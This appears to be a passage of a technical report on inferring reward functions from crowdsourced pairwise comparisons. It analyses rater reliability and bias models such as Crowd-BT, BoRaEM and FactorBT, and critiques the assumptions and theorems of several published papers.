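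Agnihotri and colleagues have no rewards in their offline data, so they cannot use the step that fixes the scale. Their bandit paper describes the estimator only as optimising β over the negative log-likelihood of the comparisons, without specifying which weights to use. If those weights are fitted to the same comparisons, without a prior and at an assumed β, the procedure returns the assumed value, whether that is 2 or 7. Scores from the online phase could fix the scale later, but the algorithm needs β from the start. The trajectory paper gives the same procedure in an appendix, but there even the online feedback consists of comparisons, so only the priors could set the scale.

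The other estimator is β = c/H, where c is a constant that the developer chooses and H is the entropy of the options that occur in the dataset, which measures how evenly the occurrences spread over the options. This makes sense for Hao and colleagues because the expert picks each action from the full list, and a more deliberate expert's picks concentrate on fewer actions, which lowers the entropy. The estimate is still crude, because it never reaches zero, even for an expert who picks at random, and it depends on the product βw, so an expert who sees large differences between actions looks deliberate.

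The estimator isn't justified for pairwise comparisons, because Agnihotri and colleagues assume that the sampling of pairs doesn't depend on the rater. Under that assumption, the entropy H carries no information about β. Their default experiment draws 20 pairs uniformly from ten options, and the entropy of the 40 occurrences averages about 2.2 whether β is 0 or 10. Setting c = 22 would give an estimate near 10 for every rater, which is the same as assuming β = 10. Elsewhere they write that the options in the dataset carry information about the expert's policy. The entropy could be useful if the expert had picked the options, but this would contradict their sampling assumption.

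Counts of only the preferred options depend on the rater's reliability, but too weakly to estimate it. With ten options and pairs drawn uniformly, the entropy of the preferred option is 2.30 for a rater who chooses at random (β = 0) and 2.11 for one who never chooses against w (β = ∞), so c/H changes by only 9% between these extremes. The appendix on trajectories refers to "net" visit counts, which elsewhere in that paper means appearances in preferred trajectories minus appearances in rejected ones. Those also depend on the rater, but they can be negative, and entropy requires nonnegative frequencies.

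### What a wrong β costs

For a single rater, a wrong β distorts some conclusions to a limited extent and others seriously. The next table shows the estimate of θ, its standard deviation and the chance that the true weight is positive, using the 15 choices out of 20, the Laplace approximation and a N(0, 1) prior on θ.

| Assumed β | Perfect knowledge | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.13 ± 0.68 (95%) | 0.74 ± 0.81 (82%) |
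| 1 | 0.88 ± 0.44 (98%) | 0.49 ± 0.75 (74%) |
| 2 | 0.52 ± 0.25 (98%) | 0.27 ± 0.72 (64%) |
| 10 | 0.11 ± 0.05 (98%) | 0.05 ± 0.71 (53%) |

The size of the reward is wrong in both columns. If the true β is 1 and the developer assumes 10, the estimated weight is about an eighth or a ninth of what it should be. With perfect knowledge, the standard deviation shrinks too, so the stated uncertainty is far too small in absolute terms, but the developer is still about equally sure of the sign. With λ = 1, the estimate shrinks but the minimum standard deviation stays at 0.71, so the developer's belief about the sign falls from 74% to about 50%. The assumed λ describes the rater's errors in fixed units, and a wrong β changes the size of her opinions relative to those units.

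The ranking of options depends much less on the assumed β. Suppose the rater prefers the more accurate answer in 15 of 20 pairs that differ only in accuracy, and the more polished answer in 11 of 20 pairs that differ only in polish. With perfect knowledge and independent N(0, 1) priors, the estimated weight on accuracy is 5.0 times the weight on polish when the assumed β is close to zero, 5.2 times at β = 1, and 5.5 times as β goes to infinity. Changing β would therefore reverse the ranking of two answers only if one's advantage in polish is between 5.0 and 5.5 times the other's advantage in accuracy. With enough comparisons, the assumed β also has little effect on predictions of the same rater's future choices, because they depend on the product βw.

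This robustness to a wrong β ends when something other than the rater's comparisons also influences the direction of θ. In the earlier example with unlimited comparisons from the polish lover, the developer with λ = 1 and a prior mean of (2, 0) reached an estimate of (1.25, 1), and A narrowly beat B. If the rater's true β is 10 and the developer assumes 5, her apparent weights double from (0.5, 2) to (1, 4), the estimate becomes (1.5, 2), and B wins by 2.20 to 1.75. Numerical scores that disagree with the rater create the same sensitivity, because the assumed β then determines how large the weights inferred from her comparisons are relative to those implied by the scores.

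## What changes when there are many raters?

One rater's comparisons determine only the product v = βw, so her reliability β can't be separated from the size of the rewards, however many pairs she compares. A second rater who judges similar pairs lets us estimate how reliable she is relative to him. Suppose for now that all raters share the same weights w and differ only in reliability. Rater s then has log-odds of β_s x·w on a pair, so the ratio of two raters' log-odds on the same pair is the ratio of their β values, whatever w is.

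In the running example, the first rater prefers the higher option in 15 of 20 pairs, which gives log-odds of 1.10. If a second rater prefers it in 18 of the same 20, her log-odds are 2.20, so her β is twice as large. This ratio is uncertain by a factor of about 1.8 in either direction with 20 pairs each, and by about 6% with 2,000 pairs each.

The data must record who made each choice, and the raters must judge pairs that differ in some of the same features, though not necessarily the same pairs. Suppose accuracy and polish deserve equal weight, but a rater with β = 1 sees only pairs that differ in accuracy, and a rater with β = 2 sees only pairs that differ in polish. A fit with a common β gives polish twice the weight of accuracy. Fitting separate β values can't correct this, because the choices are compatible with any ratio of the weights. If each rater also judges some of the other's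 pairs, the fit can estimate both the ratio of the weights and the ratio of the β values.

Overlap doesn't fix the common scale. However many raters there are, it still has to come from a prior, numerical scores or a convention.

If a rater's reliability β can be negative, the data also leave the sign of the reward function undetermined. Suppose 60 raters consistently prefer the more polished answer and 40 consistently prefer the less polished one. The model fits equally well whether the 40 or the 60 are answering backwards, because reversing the sign of every β and every reward leaves the likelihood unchanged. A prior on β that is symmetric about zero does not help choose between the two. Fixing the sign requires assuming that the raters are right on balance, or ruling out negative β altogether.

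### Raters who each have their own errors

The two-parameter model extends to M raters by giving each her own weights w_s, drawn independently around the same θ with variance 1/λ_s² in each dimension. The MAP loss becomes

J = Σₛ [ Σₙ log(1 + exp(−β_s xₛₙ·w_s)) + (λ_s²/2)‖θ − w_s‖² ] + ½(θ − μ0)ᵀ Σ0⁻¹ (θ − μ0),

where xₛₙ is the feature difference in rater s's nth comparison. Agnihotri and colleagues mention this extension in passing and say that M experts contribute M similar terms to both the preference loss and the prior loss. Their prior loss includes the prior on θ, however, and that term must appear only once. If λ = 1 and θ has a standard normal prior, repeating it M times would hold the estimate of θ at half the average of the raters' weights, even with a million raters.

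Given the raters' weights, the best θ is a weighted average of them and the prior mean:

θ = (Σ0⁻¹ + Σₛ λ_s² I)⁻¹ (Σ0⁻¹ μ0 + Σₛ λ_s² w_s).

The first factor is also the covariance of θ that would remain if each rater made unlimited comparisons. If the prior variance is 1 and every rater has the same λ, the remaining variance is 1/(1 + Mλ²), which falls roughly as 1/M. For λ = 1, the standard deviation cannot go below 0.71 with one rater, 0.30 with ten or 0.10 with a hundred.

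A fixed number of comparisons is therefore better spread over many people. The table shows 2,000 comparisons divided among raters with β = 1 and λ = 1, who prefer the higher-reward option about three times in four. The figures are normal approximations.

| Raters | Comparisons each | Standard deviation of θ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 200 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.11 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 0.06 |

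The last row is close to the 0.05 that a single perfectly knowledgeable rater would achieve with the same number of comparisons. But that result assumes we know β and λ, and one click per person gives almost no information about any individual's β. *Bayesian Decision Process for Cost-Efficient Dynamic Ranking via Crowdsourcing* (Chen, Jiao and Lin, 2016) addresses how to spend a limited budget when workers differ in reliability and pairs differ in ambiguity.

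The rater who overvalues polish distorts the estimate much less when she is one of many. Suppose nine others join her, with average weights of (2, 1), and all ten make so many comparisons that their weights are effectively known. The average across all ten is (1.85, 1.1), and with λ = 1 and a standard normal prior, the estimate of θ is (1.68, 1.00). The accurate answer A now has an estimated score 0.24 higher than the polished answer B, with a standard deviation of 0.24 for the difference. The posterior probability that A is better is 85%, up from 19% when she was the only rater.

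This improvement depends on the raters' errors being independent. If λ = 1 and half of each rater's error variance is shared by all raters, the standard deviation of θ levels off at 0.58 as raters are added, not far below the 0.71 for one rater.

### Telling carelessness from misinformation

A single rater with β = 1 and λ = 1 produces the same distribution of data as a perfectly knowledgeable one with β = 1.41. Ten raters of the first kind can be told apart from ten of the second, because raters of the first kind differ in their opinions. In the one-feature example, their true log-odds have a standard deviation of 1, whereas perfectly knowledgeable, equally careful raters have identical log-odds. With 200 comparisons per rater, sampling error produces a standard deviation of only about 0.16, so the difference would be obvious.

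With one feature, raters' log-odds could differ because of either β or w. With two or more, the direction of v = βw separates these explanations. Suppose most raters weight accuracy and polish at 2 to 1. The careless expert's v is (1, 0.5), which is short but points in the same direction as theirs. The polish lover's is (5, 20), which is long and points 49° away. Checking one rater's consistency identifies only the careless expert, but comparing her with many other raters identifies either one, provided that the others don't share the polish lover's error.

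For one person and two features, the direction of w gives only a rough estimate of λ, because chance determines how far a single draw of w lands from θ. A λ that all raters share is easier to estimate. With two features, if we knew the weights of ten raters exactly, the standard error of λ would be about 17%. As with β, the estimate is relative to the size of θ, since rescaling all the weights also rescales λ.

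The joint MAP fit still fails with more raters because it sets every w_s equal to θ and sends λ to infinity. To learn λ from the scatter, we have to average over the raters' weights instead of maximising over them.

### Three models with one number per rater

Most work on crowds uses a single reliability number per rater and a separate reward r_i for each item, without features. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, introduced the model known as Crowd-BT, in which a rater sometimes reports the reverse of a Bradley–Terry preference:

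P(s prefers i to j) = η_s σ(r_i − r_j) + (1 − η_s) σ(r_j − r_i).

A rater with η = 1 follows the Bradley–Terry model, one with η = ½ chooses at random, and one with η = 0 always reports the reverse.

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models*, instead start from Thurstone's idea that a rater compares two noisy impressions. Rater s perceives item i as r_i + ε/β_s, where ε is random noise drawn afresh for each impression, so a more careful rater has less noise. If ε has a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, the difference between two noise terms is logistic and the model is

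P(s prefers i to j) = σ(β_s (r_i − r_j)).

This is the choice rule with deliberateness β, applied to item rewards. With normal noise, the same reasoning gives

P(s prefers i to j) = Φ(β_s (r_i − r_j)/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For β = 1 and a gap of 1, this is the 76% from Thurstone's simplest case. Jin and colleagues also cover adversarial raters, who see item i as worth C − r_i for some constant C. This is equivalent to a negative β, so the fit doesn't need a separate search over which raters are hostile.

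The first two models treat easy pairs very differently. The next table compares a careful rater with two less reliable raters, whose parameters make them equally accurate at a reward gap of 1.

| Reward gap | Careful rater (β = 1 or η = 1) | Scaled model, β = 0.5 | Crowd-BT, η = 0.765 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 56% | 56% |
| 1 | 73% | 62% | 62% |
| 4 | 98% | 88% | 76% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 99% | 76% |

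On hard pairs, the models are nearly equivalent, with β approximately equal to 2η − 1. On easy pairs, mistakes become rare under the scaled model, but Crowd-BT's error rate never falls below a fixed level, however large the reward gap. The scaled model therefore suits a rater who tries but perceives quality imprecisely, while Crowd-BT suits one who, on a fixed fraction of questions, clicks without reading or misremembers which button means "better".

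The choice of rater model also affects how much one bad click can move the fit. When a rater contradicts a gap of 10, the scaled model with β = 0.5 adds 5.0 to the loss, and that amount grows in proportion to the gap. Crowd-BT adds only 1.4, which is nearly its maximum for this rater. The normal model is the most sensitive of the three because its curve has thinner tails. If we match its slope at zero to that of the logistic curve, a contradiction with logistic log-odds of 10 adds 22 to the loss instead of 10.

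Crowd-BT can recover some information about the reward scale that the scaled model can't. A rater's accuracy on easy pairs gives η directly, and the drop in accuracy on harder pairs then determines the reward gaps. This information comes entirely from the assumed shape of the curve relating accuracy to reward gap, and it disappears if the dataset contains only pairs with similar rewards. Jin and colleagues object that Crowd-BT departs from the additive noise of Thurstone's model and so doesn't extend easily to rankings of three or more items.

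None of these models can represent the polish lover. If the feature differences between paired options are equally likely to point in any direction, she picks the better option about 73% of the time. A model with one number per rater would therefore estimate that she is moderately careless, although all her mistakes are on the same kind of pair.

### Fitting thousands of workers

The loss is convex in the rewards when the β values are fixed, and in the β values when the rewards are fixed, but not in both together, so Jin and colleagues alternate small gradient steps on the two. Shejole and colleagues' algorithm, BoRaEM, fits the same scaled logistic model by expectation–maximisation (EM), which repeatedly replaces hidden variables with their expected values and then refits the parameters.

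The hidden variables are the Pólya–Gamma variables from the exact sampler, one per comparison. For comparison n, let dₙ be the preferred item's reward minus the rejected item's, and let zₙ = β_s dₙ be the current log-odds. One round has four steps:

1. Compute the expected hidden variable for every comparison, κₙ = tanh(zₙ/2)/(2zₙ), or ¼ when zₙ = 0.
2. Update each worker's competence, β_s = ½ Σ dₙ / (Σ κₙ dₙ² + 1/σ_β²), where the sums run over that worker's comparisons and σ_β² is the variance of a normal prior on β centred at zero.
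3. Update all the rewards together by solving a linear system H r = b.
4. Centre and rescale the rewards, and adjust every β_s to compensate.

The algorithm repeats steps 2 and 3 several times before it recomputes κ.

If a worker makes 20 comparisons between items whose rewards differ by 1 and gets 15 right, the numerator in step 2 is ½ × (15 − 5) = 5. Starting from β = 0.8 without a prior, successive rounds give 1.05, 1.09 and 1.10, approaching the exact answer of ln 3. With the default σ_β = 1, the estimate converges to 0.88, which is also the MAP estimate for a weight with a standard normal prior. A worker who got 5 of the 20 right would have the same β with a minus sign.

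In the linear system in step 3, entry b_i is half the sum of β_s over the comparisons that item i won, minus half the same sum over those it lost. The off-diagonal entry of H for items i and j is −Σ β_s² κₙ, summed over the comparisons between them, and the diagonal entries make each row sum to zero. A worker with β near zero has almost no influence on the rewards, and a negative β reverses a worker's votes. The solution with mean zero is unique if the comparisons by workers with nonzero β link all the items.

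The order of the first updates matters when implementing the algorithm. The published pseudocode updates β before the rewards, but the described starting point sets every reward to zero. All the dₙ are then zero, so step 2 sets every β to zero, and step 3 returns zero rewards again. Updating the rewards first avoids this problem. If every β starts at 0.8, the first rewards follow the majority of votes, so the positive starting value builds in the assumption that raters are right on balance.

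### What the convergence theorem guarantees

The refitting in steps 2 and 3 has many possible solutions because β and r multiply each other. Under the model, the matrix of log-odds, with one row per worker and one column per item, is a product of β and r. Refitting fits this product to a target matrix defined by the current κ values. Shejole and colleagues prove that every local minimum of this problem lies near the global one, within a distance proportional to how far the target is from being such a product. Ordinary disagreement makes that departure positive, so the guarantee is exact only in the unusual case where the target is exactly a product of β and r.

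The theorem also assumes rewards between −0.1 and 0.1 and competence between −1 and 1, so no worker prefers any item to another more than 55% of the time. The algorithm rescales the rewards to a root-mean-square of 1, which is ten times the largest reward the theorem allows.

Two other assumptions are hard to satisfy together. Each worker's comparisons must contain no cycle, so a worker who compares A with B and B with C cannot compare A with C. With K items, each worker can therefore compare at most K − 1 different pairs. But the proof also requires several million randomly drawn comparisons for every combination of worker and item, and that many would almost surely contain cycles. FaceAge, the larger of the paper's two real datasets, has less than one comparison per hundred such combinations.

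The paper concludes that the whole algorithm never lowers the likelihood from one round to the next and that its estimates converge to a stationary point. This point may not be the global maximum, and the theorem doesn't bound its distance from the true rewards. Jin and colleagues do bound that distance for their gradient method. With n items and m raters who each make k comparisons, the remaining error is of order n² log(mn²)/(mk), so it shrinks as the total number of comparisons grows. But their proof requires a starting point already close to the true rewards and accuracies. Shejole and colleagues offer some reassurance from experiments in which BoRaEM's results changed little when they varied the starting competence.

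### How much does modelling reliability help?

Shejole and colleagues compared the methods on two real datasets. FaceAge has 250,249 age comparisons by 4,091 workers, covering 9,150 photographs with known ages. Passage, which comes from the Crowd-BT paper, has 11,763 judgments by 624 workers about the reading difficulty of 472 texts with known levels. Accuracy is the share of all item pairs that the fitted rewards put in the right order.

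| Method | FaceAge | Passage | Seconds for FaceAge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, all workers equal | 79.01% | 68.04% | 0.9 |
| Crowd-BT | 79.17% | 70.02% | 138 |
| Scaled model, normal noise | 79.17% | 69.30% | 41 |
| Scaled model, logistic, gradient steps | 79.20% | 69.53% | 83 |
| Scaled model, logistic, BoRaEM | 79.21% | 69.59% | 6.6 |

On FaceAge, learning 4,091 reliabilities gains only 0.2 percentage points, because the spammers had already been removed and, with an average of 55 comparisons per photograph, the remaining workers' errors largely cancel. On Passage, the gain is 1.6 points for BoRaEM and 2.0 for Crowd-BT. The differences among the models that include reliability are too small to favor any one of them, especially since the last two rows are fits of the same model, and BoRaEM's clearest advantage is speed.

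The results change when some workers are spammers. Shejole and colleagues added artificial workers to FaceAge, up to 0.8 for each original worker, or 44.4% of the total. In three separate tests, the artificial workers chose at random, always picked the same side of the screen, or gave inverted or misleading answers. A fourth test mixed all three types. The scaled models were the most robust, followed by Crowd-BT, while plain Bradley–Terry lost a lot of accuracy.

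A rough calculation shows why inverted answers hurt most. On close pairs, plain Bradley–Terry depends on net votes. Adding 80% more workers who choose at random leaves the expected net votes unchanged but increases the noise, which is like keeping 56% of the original comparisons. If the added workers all reverse the honest preference, they add the same noise and also cancel four-fifths of the net votes, which is like keeping one comparison in 45. A model that allows negative β can correct for these reversed votes and even learn from them. But if more than half of all workers were reversed, the fit would reverse the ranking instead.

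In simulations with 500 workers, 100 items and true competence between 0 and 1, plain Bradley–Terry was more accurate than the reliability models when data were sparse. The smallest dataset had 2,000 comparisons, or four per worker, which is too few to estimate the extra parameter β for any worker. The reliability models were more accurate with denser data.

In another set of simulations, competence was uniform between −1 and 1, so on average the workers did no better than chance. Plain Bradley–Terry did poorly, as expected when votes nearly cancel, but BoRaEM did well. However, the likelihood can't determine the overall sign in this setting. Shejole and colleagues report identical performance for starting competences of β and −β, though these lead to exactly reversed rankings. This suggests that they aligned the sign before scoring, which a user without the true ranking couldn't do.

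### A prior that presumes raters reliable

BoRaEM's prior on competence is centred at zero, so the model assumes a worker chooses at random until there is evidence otherwise. A worker with a single comparison that agrees with a fitted gap of 1 gets β = 0.40, and one with 20 such comparisons gets 2.13.

Gao, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *E3mo-Bench*, make the opposite presumption. They built a benchmark for how well AI models understand emotions in video, and asked people which of two videos ranked higher on one dimension, such as how positive the emotion is. Raters could also answer that the videos were similar. The model adds a margin δ > 0 for such ties, so with a score gap of Δ the probabilities of "higher" and "lower" are σ(Δ − δ) and σ(−Δ − δ), and "similar" takes the rest. Rater k follows these probabilities with probability η_k and otherwise picks one of the three answers at random:

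q = η_k p + (1 − η_k)/3,

where p is the probability of the observed answer without guessing. In contrast to Crowd-BT, an unreliable rater here guesses rather than reversing the answer, so the model can't represent an adversary.

Each η_k has a Beta(10, 2) prior, which adds

−9 log η_k − log(1 − η_k)

to the MAP loss. This is equivalent to having already seen the rater answer properly nine times and guess once. With no data the estimate is therefore 0.9, and it moves down only if the rater's answers repeatedly conflict with the fitted scores. At η = 0.9, even the most surprising answer has a probability of at least 1 in 30, so a single contradiction can add no more than 3.4 to the loss.

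The fit optimises the video scores, the reliabilities and the tie margin together. The scale doesn't collapse, because 383 anchor videos have fixed scores, taken from direct ratings by 15 people on a 1-to-9 scale. The other videos' scores are penalised by the square of their distance from an initial guess, and this penalty weakens as comparisons accumulate. The penalty is not strictly a prior, since a prior shouldn't depend on the amount of data.

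Gao and colleagues estimate the uncertainty in each score with a simplified Laplace approximation that ignores correlations between parameters. This treats all other scores and reliabilities as known, so it tends to understate the uncertainty. They stop collecting comparisons when the average uncertainty falls below a threshold, so they may stop too soon.

As a check, they hid the direct ratings of about 95% of the anchors for one dimension and re-estimated them from comparisons. The estimates had a correlation of 0.90 and a rank correlation of 0.91 with the original ratings. They estimated that this method cost roughly 60% as much as direct ratings.

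They also replaced the human raters with a committee of five AI models, and the results show the benefits of pooling and weighting separately. On one dimension, the best single model reached a rank correlation of 0.70 with human ratings. An equally weighted vote reached 0.74, and weighting the models by their performance on anchor videos raised the correlation to 0.76.

### From item rewards to a linear reward

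Estimating a separate reward for each item works for FaceAge because every photograph appears in many comparisons. In the file of 200 medical questions, each answer appears only once, so the comparisons split the 400 answers into 200 unconnected pairs. Item rewards therefore can't be used to relate one question to another, and raters who judged different questions have no items in common.

If item rewards are available, one can regress them on the items' features to get the feature weights. The regression should count items with few comparisons less, because their rewards are less certain. This two-stage approach also needs a prior for items that won or lost every comparison.

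It is usually simpler to put the features into the model from the start. Replacing dₙ with xₙ·w leaves the update for each worker's β unchanged, and the linear system for the rewards becomes

(Σₙ β_s² κₙ xₙxₙᵀ + S⁻¹) w = ½ Σₙ β_s xₙ + S⁻¹m,

where s is the worker who made comparison n, and m and S are the prior mean and covariance of w. With two features this system has two unknowns instead of 400, and any two raters whose pairs vary in the same features now overlap. Shejole and colleagues leave learning feature weights in this way to future work. *Inferring object rankings based on noisy pairwise comparisons from multiple annotators* describes EM algorithms that combine several annotators' judgments with attributes of the objects.

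To let raters hold their own mistaken weights as well, we can solve a similar system for each rater, with her weights pulled towards the current θ:

(β_s² Σₙ κₙ xₙxₙᵀ + λ_s² I) w_s = ½ β_s Σₙ xₙ + λ_s² θ,

where the sums run over her own comparisons. Then θ is updated to the weighted average of the w_s and the prior mean, and the cycle repeats. With β_s and λ_s held fixed, this converges to the MAP estimate for all M raters. A rater with only a few comparisons stays close to θ, while one with thousands gets weights of her own.

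## What must be true of the raters?

Minimizing the MAP loss gives the right reward only if raters behave as the model assumes. The loss depends on seven assumptions, each of which corresponds to a particular part of it.

| Assumption | Part of the loss that relies on it |
|---|---|
| Choices are independent given w | The plain sum over comparisons |
| One β holds for every pair | The single factor β |
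| Choice errors follow the logistic curve | The form log(1 + exp(−β x·w)) |
| The error w − θ centres on zero and is equally large in all directions | The penalty (λ²/2)‖θ − w‖² |
| One true reward exists for everyone | The single θ |
| The choice of pairs carries no information about the reward | The absence of a term for the options' own probability |
| The rater doesn't change | One w and one β for all rows |

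Some violations of these assumptions make the stated uncertainty too small without biasing the estimate. Others bias the estimate, and then more comparisons make a wrong answer look more certain.

### Independent choices

The loss adds one term per comparison, so twenty answers count as twenty independent pieces of evidence. Suppose a rater sees each of ten pairs twice, remembers her first answer and repeats it. The estimate still converges to the right value, but the twenty answers contain only as much information as ten, so the standard error should be 1.41 times the value computed from the curvature of the loss.

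Crowdsourcing platforms often hand out tasks in batches. Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*, cite earlier work on answers that depend on the other tasks in the same batch. If the errors within a batch of ten similar pairs have a correlation of 0.1, the variance of the estimate is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times what the loss implies, because the loss treats errors as independent. Keeping or dropping whole batches in the perturbed refits, instead of single comparisons, can account for this correlation if there are many batches.

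### One β for every pair

Variation in a rater's reliability, β, does the most harm when it correlates with which features differ between the answers. Suppose a cardiologist judges answers about the heart with β = 3 and answers about skin with β = 0.3. She gives accuracy and polish a weight of 1 each, and every pair differs by one unit in one of them. If both features vary equally often in both topics, a fit with a constant β estimates βw as 1.17 for each feature and still ranks the answers correctly. But if the heart pairs differ only in accuracy and the skin pairs only in polish, the fit gives accuracy ten times the weight of polish.

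Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, replaced the constant β with a function of the pair. They trained simulated agents to balance a pole on a cart and to make a figure walk. The comparisons came from four synthetic teachers, each reliable in a different region of the task. The table gives the final reward over five runs.

| How the algorithm picked the teacher | Pole balancing | Walking |
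|---|---|---|
| At random | 396 ± 338 | 259 ± 186 |
| Highest β for the pair | 756 ± 334 | 890 ± 95 |

The gain on walking is about seven standard errors, but the gain on pole balancing is only 1.7 and could be due to chance. The algorithm was given the true β values, so the experiment measures how much knowing the teachers' expertise helps. It doesn't test whether an algorithm can learn that expertise, and Daniels-Koch and Freedman report that their preliminary attempts suggest this is hard.

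The obvious fix is to give each rater a separate β for each topic. As with separate raters, the ratio of two topics' β values is identifiable only if pairs in both topics differ in some of the same features.

### Errors that follow the logistic curve

The exact curve often matters less than one might fear. Let x be the features of the first option minus those of the second, and suppose the rater prefers the first with probability g(x·w), where g is some increasing curve other than the logistic. With unlimited data and no prior, the fitted weights v satisfy

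E[x σ(x·v)] = E[x g(x·w)].

If x has a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance S, integration by parts turns the left-hand side into Sv times a positive number and the right-hand side into Sw times another positive number. So v is proportional to w. The fitted weight vector has the wrong length but ranks all options correctly. The same argument applies when β varies at random from pair to pair, because averaging over β only changes the shape of g.

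Real features aren't normally distributed, so the estimated direction of βw can be wrong too. For example, suppose a rater's true βw is (4, 1), with accuracy weighted 4 and polish 1, and each pair differs by one unit in a single feature. If she clicks at random on a fifth of the questions, she picks the more accurate answer 89% of the time instead of 98%, and the more polished one 68% of the time instead of 73%. The fit returns (2.05, 0.78), which makes accuracy count 2.6 times as much as polish instead of four times. Crowd-BT and the guessing model from *E3mo-Bench* correct this error because both allow for mistakes on easy pairs.

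Small deviations can matter a lot when choices are nearly unanimous. A rater with log-odds of 8 should make about one mistake in 3,000 choices. If she clicks at random 1% of the time, her error rate rises by only half a percentage point, but the fitted log-odds fall to 5.2.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied this kind of sensitivity for demonstrations, where an algorithm infers the reward from a person's actions. They have a negative and a positive result. The negative result is that for any dataset of continuous actions, some human model arbitrarily close to the assumed one leads to a very large error in the inferred reward. Their construction changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions that appear in the dataset, which they consider unlikely in practice.

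The positive result needs the logarithm of each action's probability to curve downwards in the reward parameters by at least some c > 0. In that case

expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × model error,

where the model error is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the assumed choice probabilities are from the true ones. For comparisons with one feature, β = 1 and a feature difference of 1, c is the smallest value of p(1 − p). The factor 2/c is then about 10 if log-odds stay between −1 and 1, but about 300 if they range from −5 to 5. With several features the condition fails as stated, since one comparison has curvature only along its own feature difference, although something similar can hold on average over a varied dataset. The theorem also assumes that the data determine a unique reward, which rules out the problem of the unknown β from the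 start.

Experiments by Hong and colleagues are consistent with the positive result. The researchers simulated people who underestimate randomness, are short-sighted or are still learning, in small grid worlds and a spacecraft-landing game. They also recorded landing attempts by ten human players, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the pad. The error in the inferred reward fell steadily as the assumed model got closer to the players' actual behaviour.

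This is a reason to improve the rater model, and it doesn't show that the default model is good enough. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) compared inference that is given the type of irrationality with inference that always assumes a noisily rational person with β = 10. The wrong assumption harmed inference far more than the irrationality itself did. In one of their examples, a short-sighted person walks to a small nearby reward because a larger one is beyond her planning horizon. The default model infers that the larger reward can't be much better.

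### Errors that centre on zero

The penalty (λ²/2)‖θ − w‖² makes every direction of error equally likely, and the extension to many raters also makes their errors independent. Errors don't average out if raters share a bias, such as a liking for long answers. Write rater s's weights as

w_s = θ + b + e_s,

where b is the shared bias and e_s is her own error. As raters are added, the estimate converges to θ + b.

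Suppose the medical answers have a third feature, length, with a true weight of zero, and that raters on average give it a weight of 1. With a hundred raters, λ = 1, a standard normal prior and unlimited comparisons, the estimated weight on length is 0.99 with a standard deviation of 0.10. The posterior therefore places almost all of its probability on padding improving an answer. No number of comparisons can correct this, because adding a vector to θ and subtracting it from b leaves the probability of every click unchanged.

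When most raters share a bias, any method that scores raters by agreement makes the problem worse, because it rates those without the bias as less reliable. Suppose the two answers in each pair differ by one unit in quality and one unit in length, and the better answer is the longer one half the time. Most raters have log-odds equal to the quality difference plus the length difference, so the fitted rewards differ by 2 when the better answer is longer and by 0 when it is shorter. These raters get β = 1. Now add one rater who is just as careful but ignores length. Her log-odds favour the better answer by 1 in every pair. She gets β = 0.5, estimated only from the pairs with a fitted gap of 2, because β has no effect on the predicted choice when the gap is 0. A rater who values quality equally but likes short answers as much as the majority likes long ones gets β = 0, the same as a spammer.

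Position on the screen is easier to deal with than length, because it isn't a property of either answer. If a rater leans towards the left-hand option, her log-odds become

β x·w + g,

where x is now left minus right and g is the lean. Take a true log-odds of 1 and g = 1. If the better answer appears on each side equally often, the rater picks it in 88% of the pairs where it is on the left and in 50% of the others, and a fit without g returns 0.80. If the better answer is always on the left, the fit returns 2. With random sides and g in the model, the fit recovers both numbers. Without random sides, a developer who always puts the new model's answer on the left can't tell a better model from a better position.

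### Two models with bias terms

Bugakova and colleagues' model, FactorBT, treats a biased answer as a separate kind of answer. In this report's notation, worker s prefers item i to item j with probability

q_s σ(r_i − r_j) + (1 − q_s) σ(z·b_s).

With probability q_s the worker compares the items. Otherwise the answer depends only on z, a list of features that ought to be irrelevant, such as the position of item i (+1 for left, −1 for right). The vector b_s holds the worker's sensitivity to each feature. If a worker always clicks left, Crowd-BT can only assign them an η near ½, which discards all of their answers.

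On simulated data with 100 items, 100 workers and 4,000 answers, the fitted scores correlated with the true ones at 0.92, and the fitted values of the parameter underlying q_s correlated with theirs at 0.81. The paper reports a ranking accuracy of 0.51, which by its own definition is close to chance. That doesn't fit with a correlation of 0.92, so one of the two figures is probably wrong.

Bugakova and colleagues ran a test on 13,856 real judgments of which of two texts is harder to read. They added artificial workers who always chose the first text, up to the number of real workers. Only FactorBT stayed stable. It was also the most accurate method before they added any artificial workers, which suggests that the real workers had some position bias too.

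Their other tests used search results. Workers on a platform owned by Yandex compared Google's first page of results with Yandex's fifth page, for 133 queries. Google should win easily, but some workers recognised the Yandex design and favoured it. When the researchers added workers who always clicked the left option, only FactorBT and plain Bradley–Terry kept Google ahead throughout.

In a second dataset, workers compared Yandex's first page with Google's results for a spoiled query, such as "Tom" instead of "Tom and Jerry". Half the added spammers always clicked left and half always chose Yandex. On this dataset Crowd-BT looked more stable than FactorBT, which Bugakova and colleagues found puzzling. Crowd-BT treats a worker who always chooses Yandex as reliable and gives that worker's answers more weight, which may have helped in this case because Yandex happened to be the right answer.

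The other model, BARP, puts the bias inside the comparison. Shejole and colleagues credit it to Ferrara and colleagues (2024) and give its choice probability as

σ(r_i − r_j + b_s(g_i − g_j)),

where g is 1 for items in a certain group and 0 for the rest, and b_s is the evaluator's bias towards that group. The group could be one sex in a set of photographs, or long answers in a set of medical ones. Under BARP, a large enough quality gap overcomes the bias. An evaluator with a bias of 1 towards the worse item still picks the better one 95% of the time when the gap is 4. Under FactorBT, a worker who gives a biased answer a fifth of the time, always for the worse item, picks the better one only 79% of the time at that gap, and never more than 80% at any gap.

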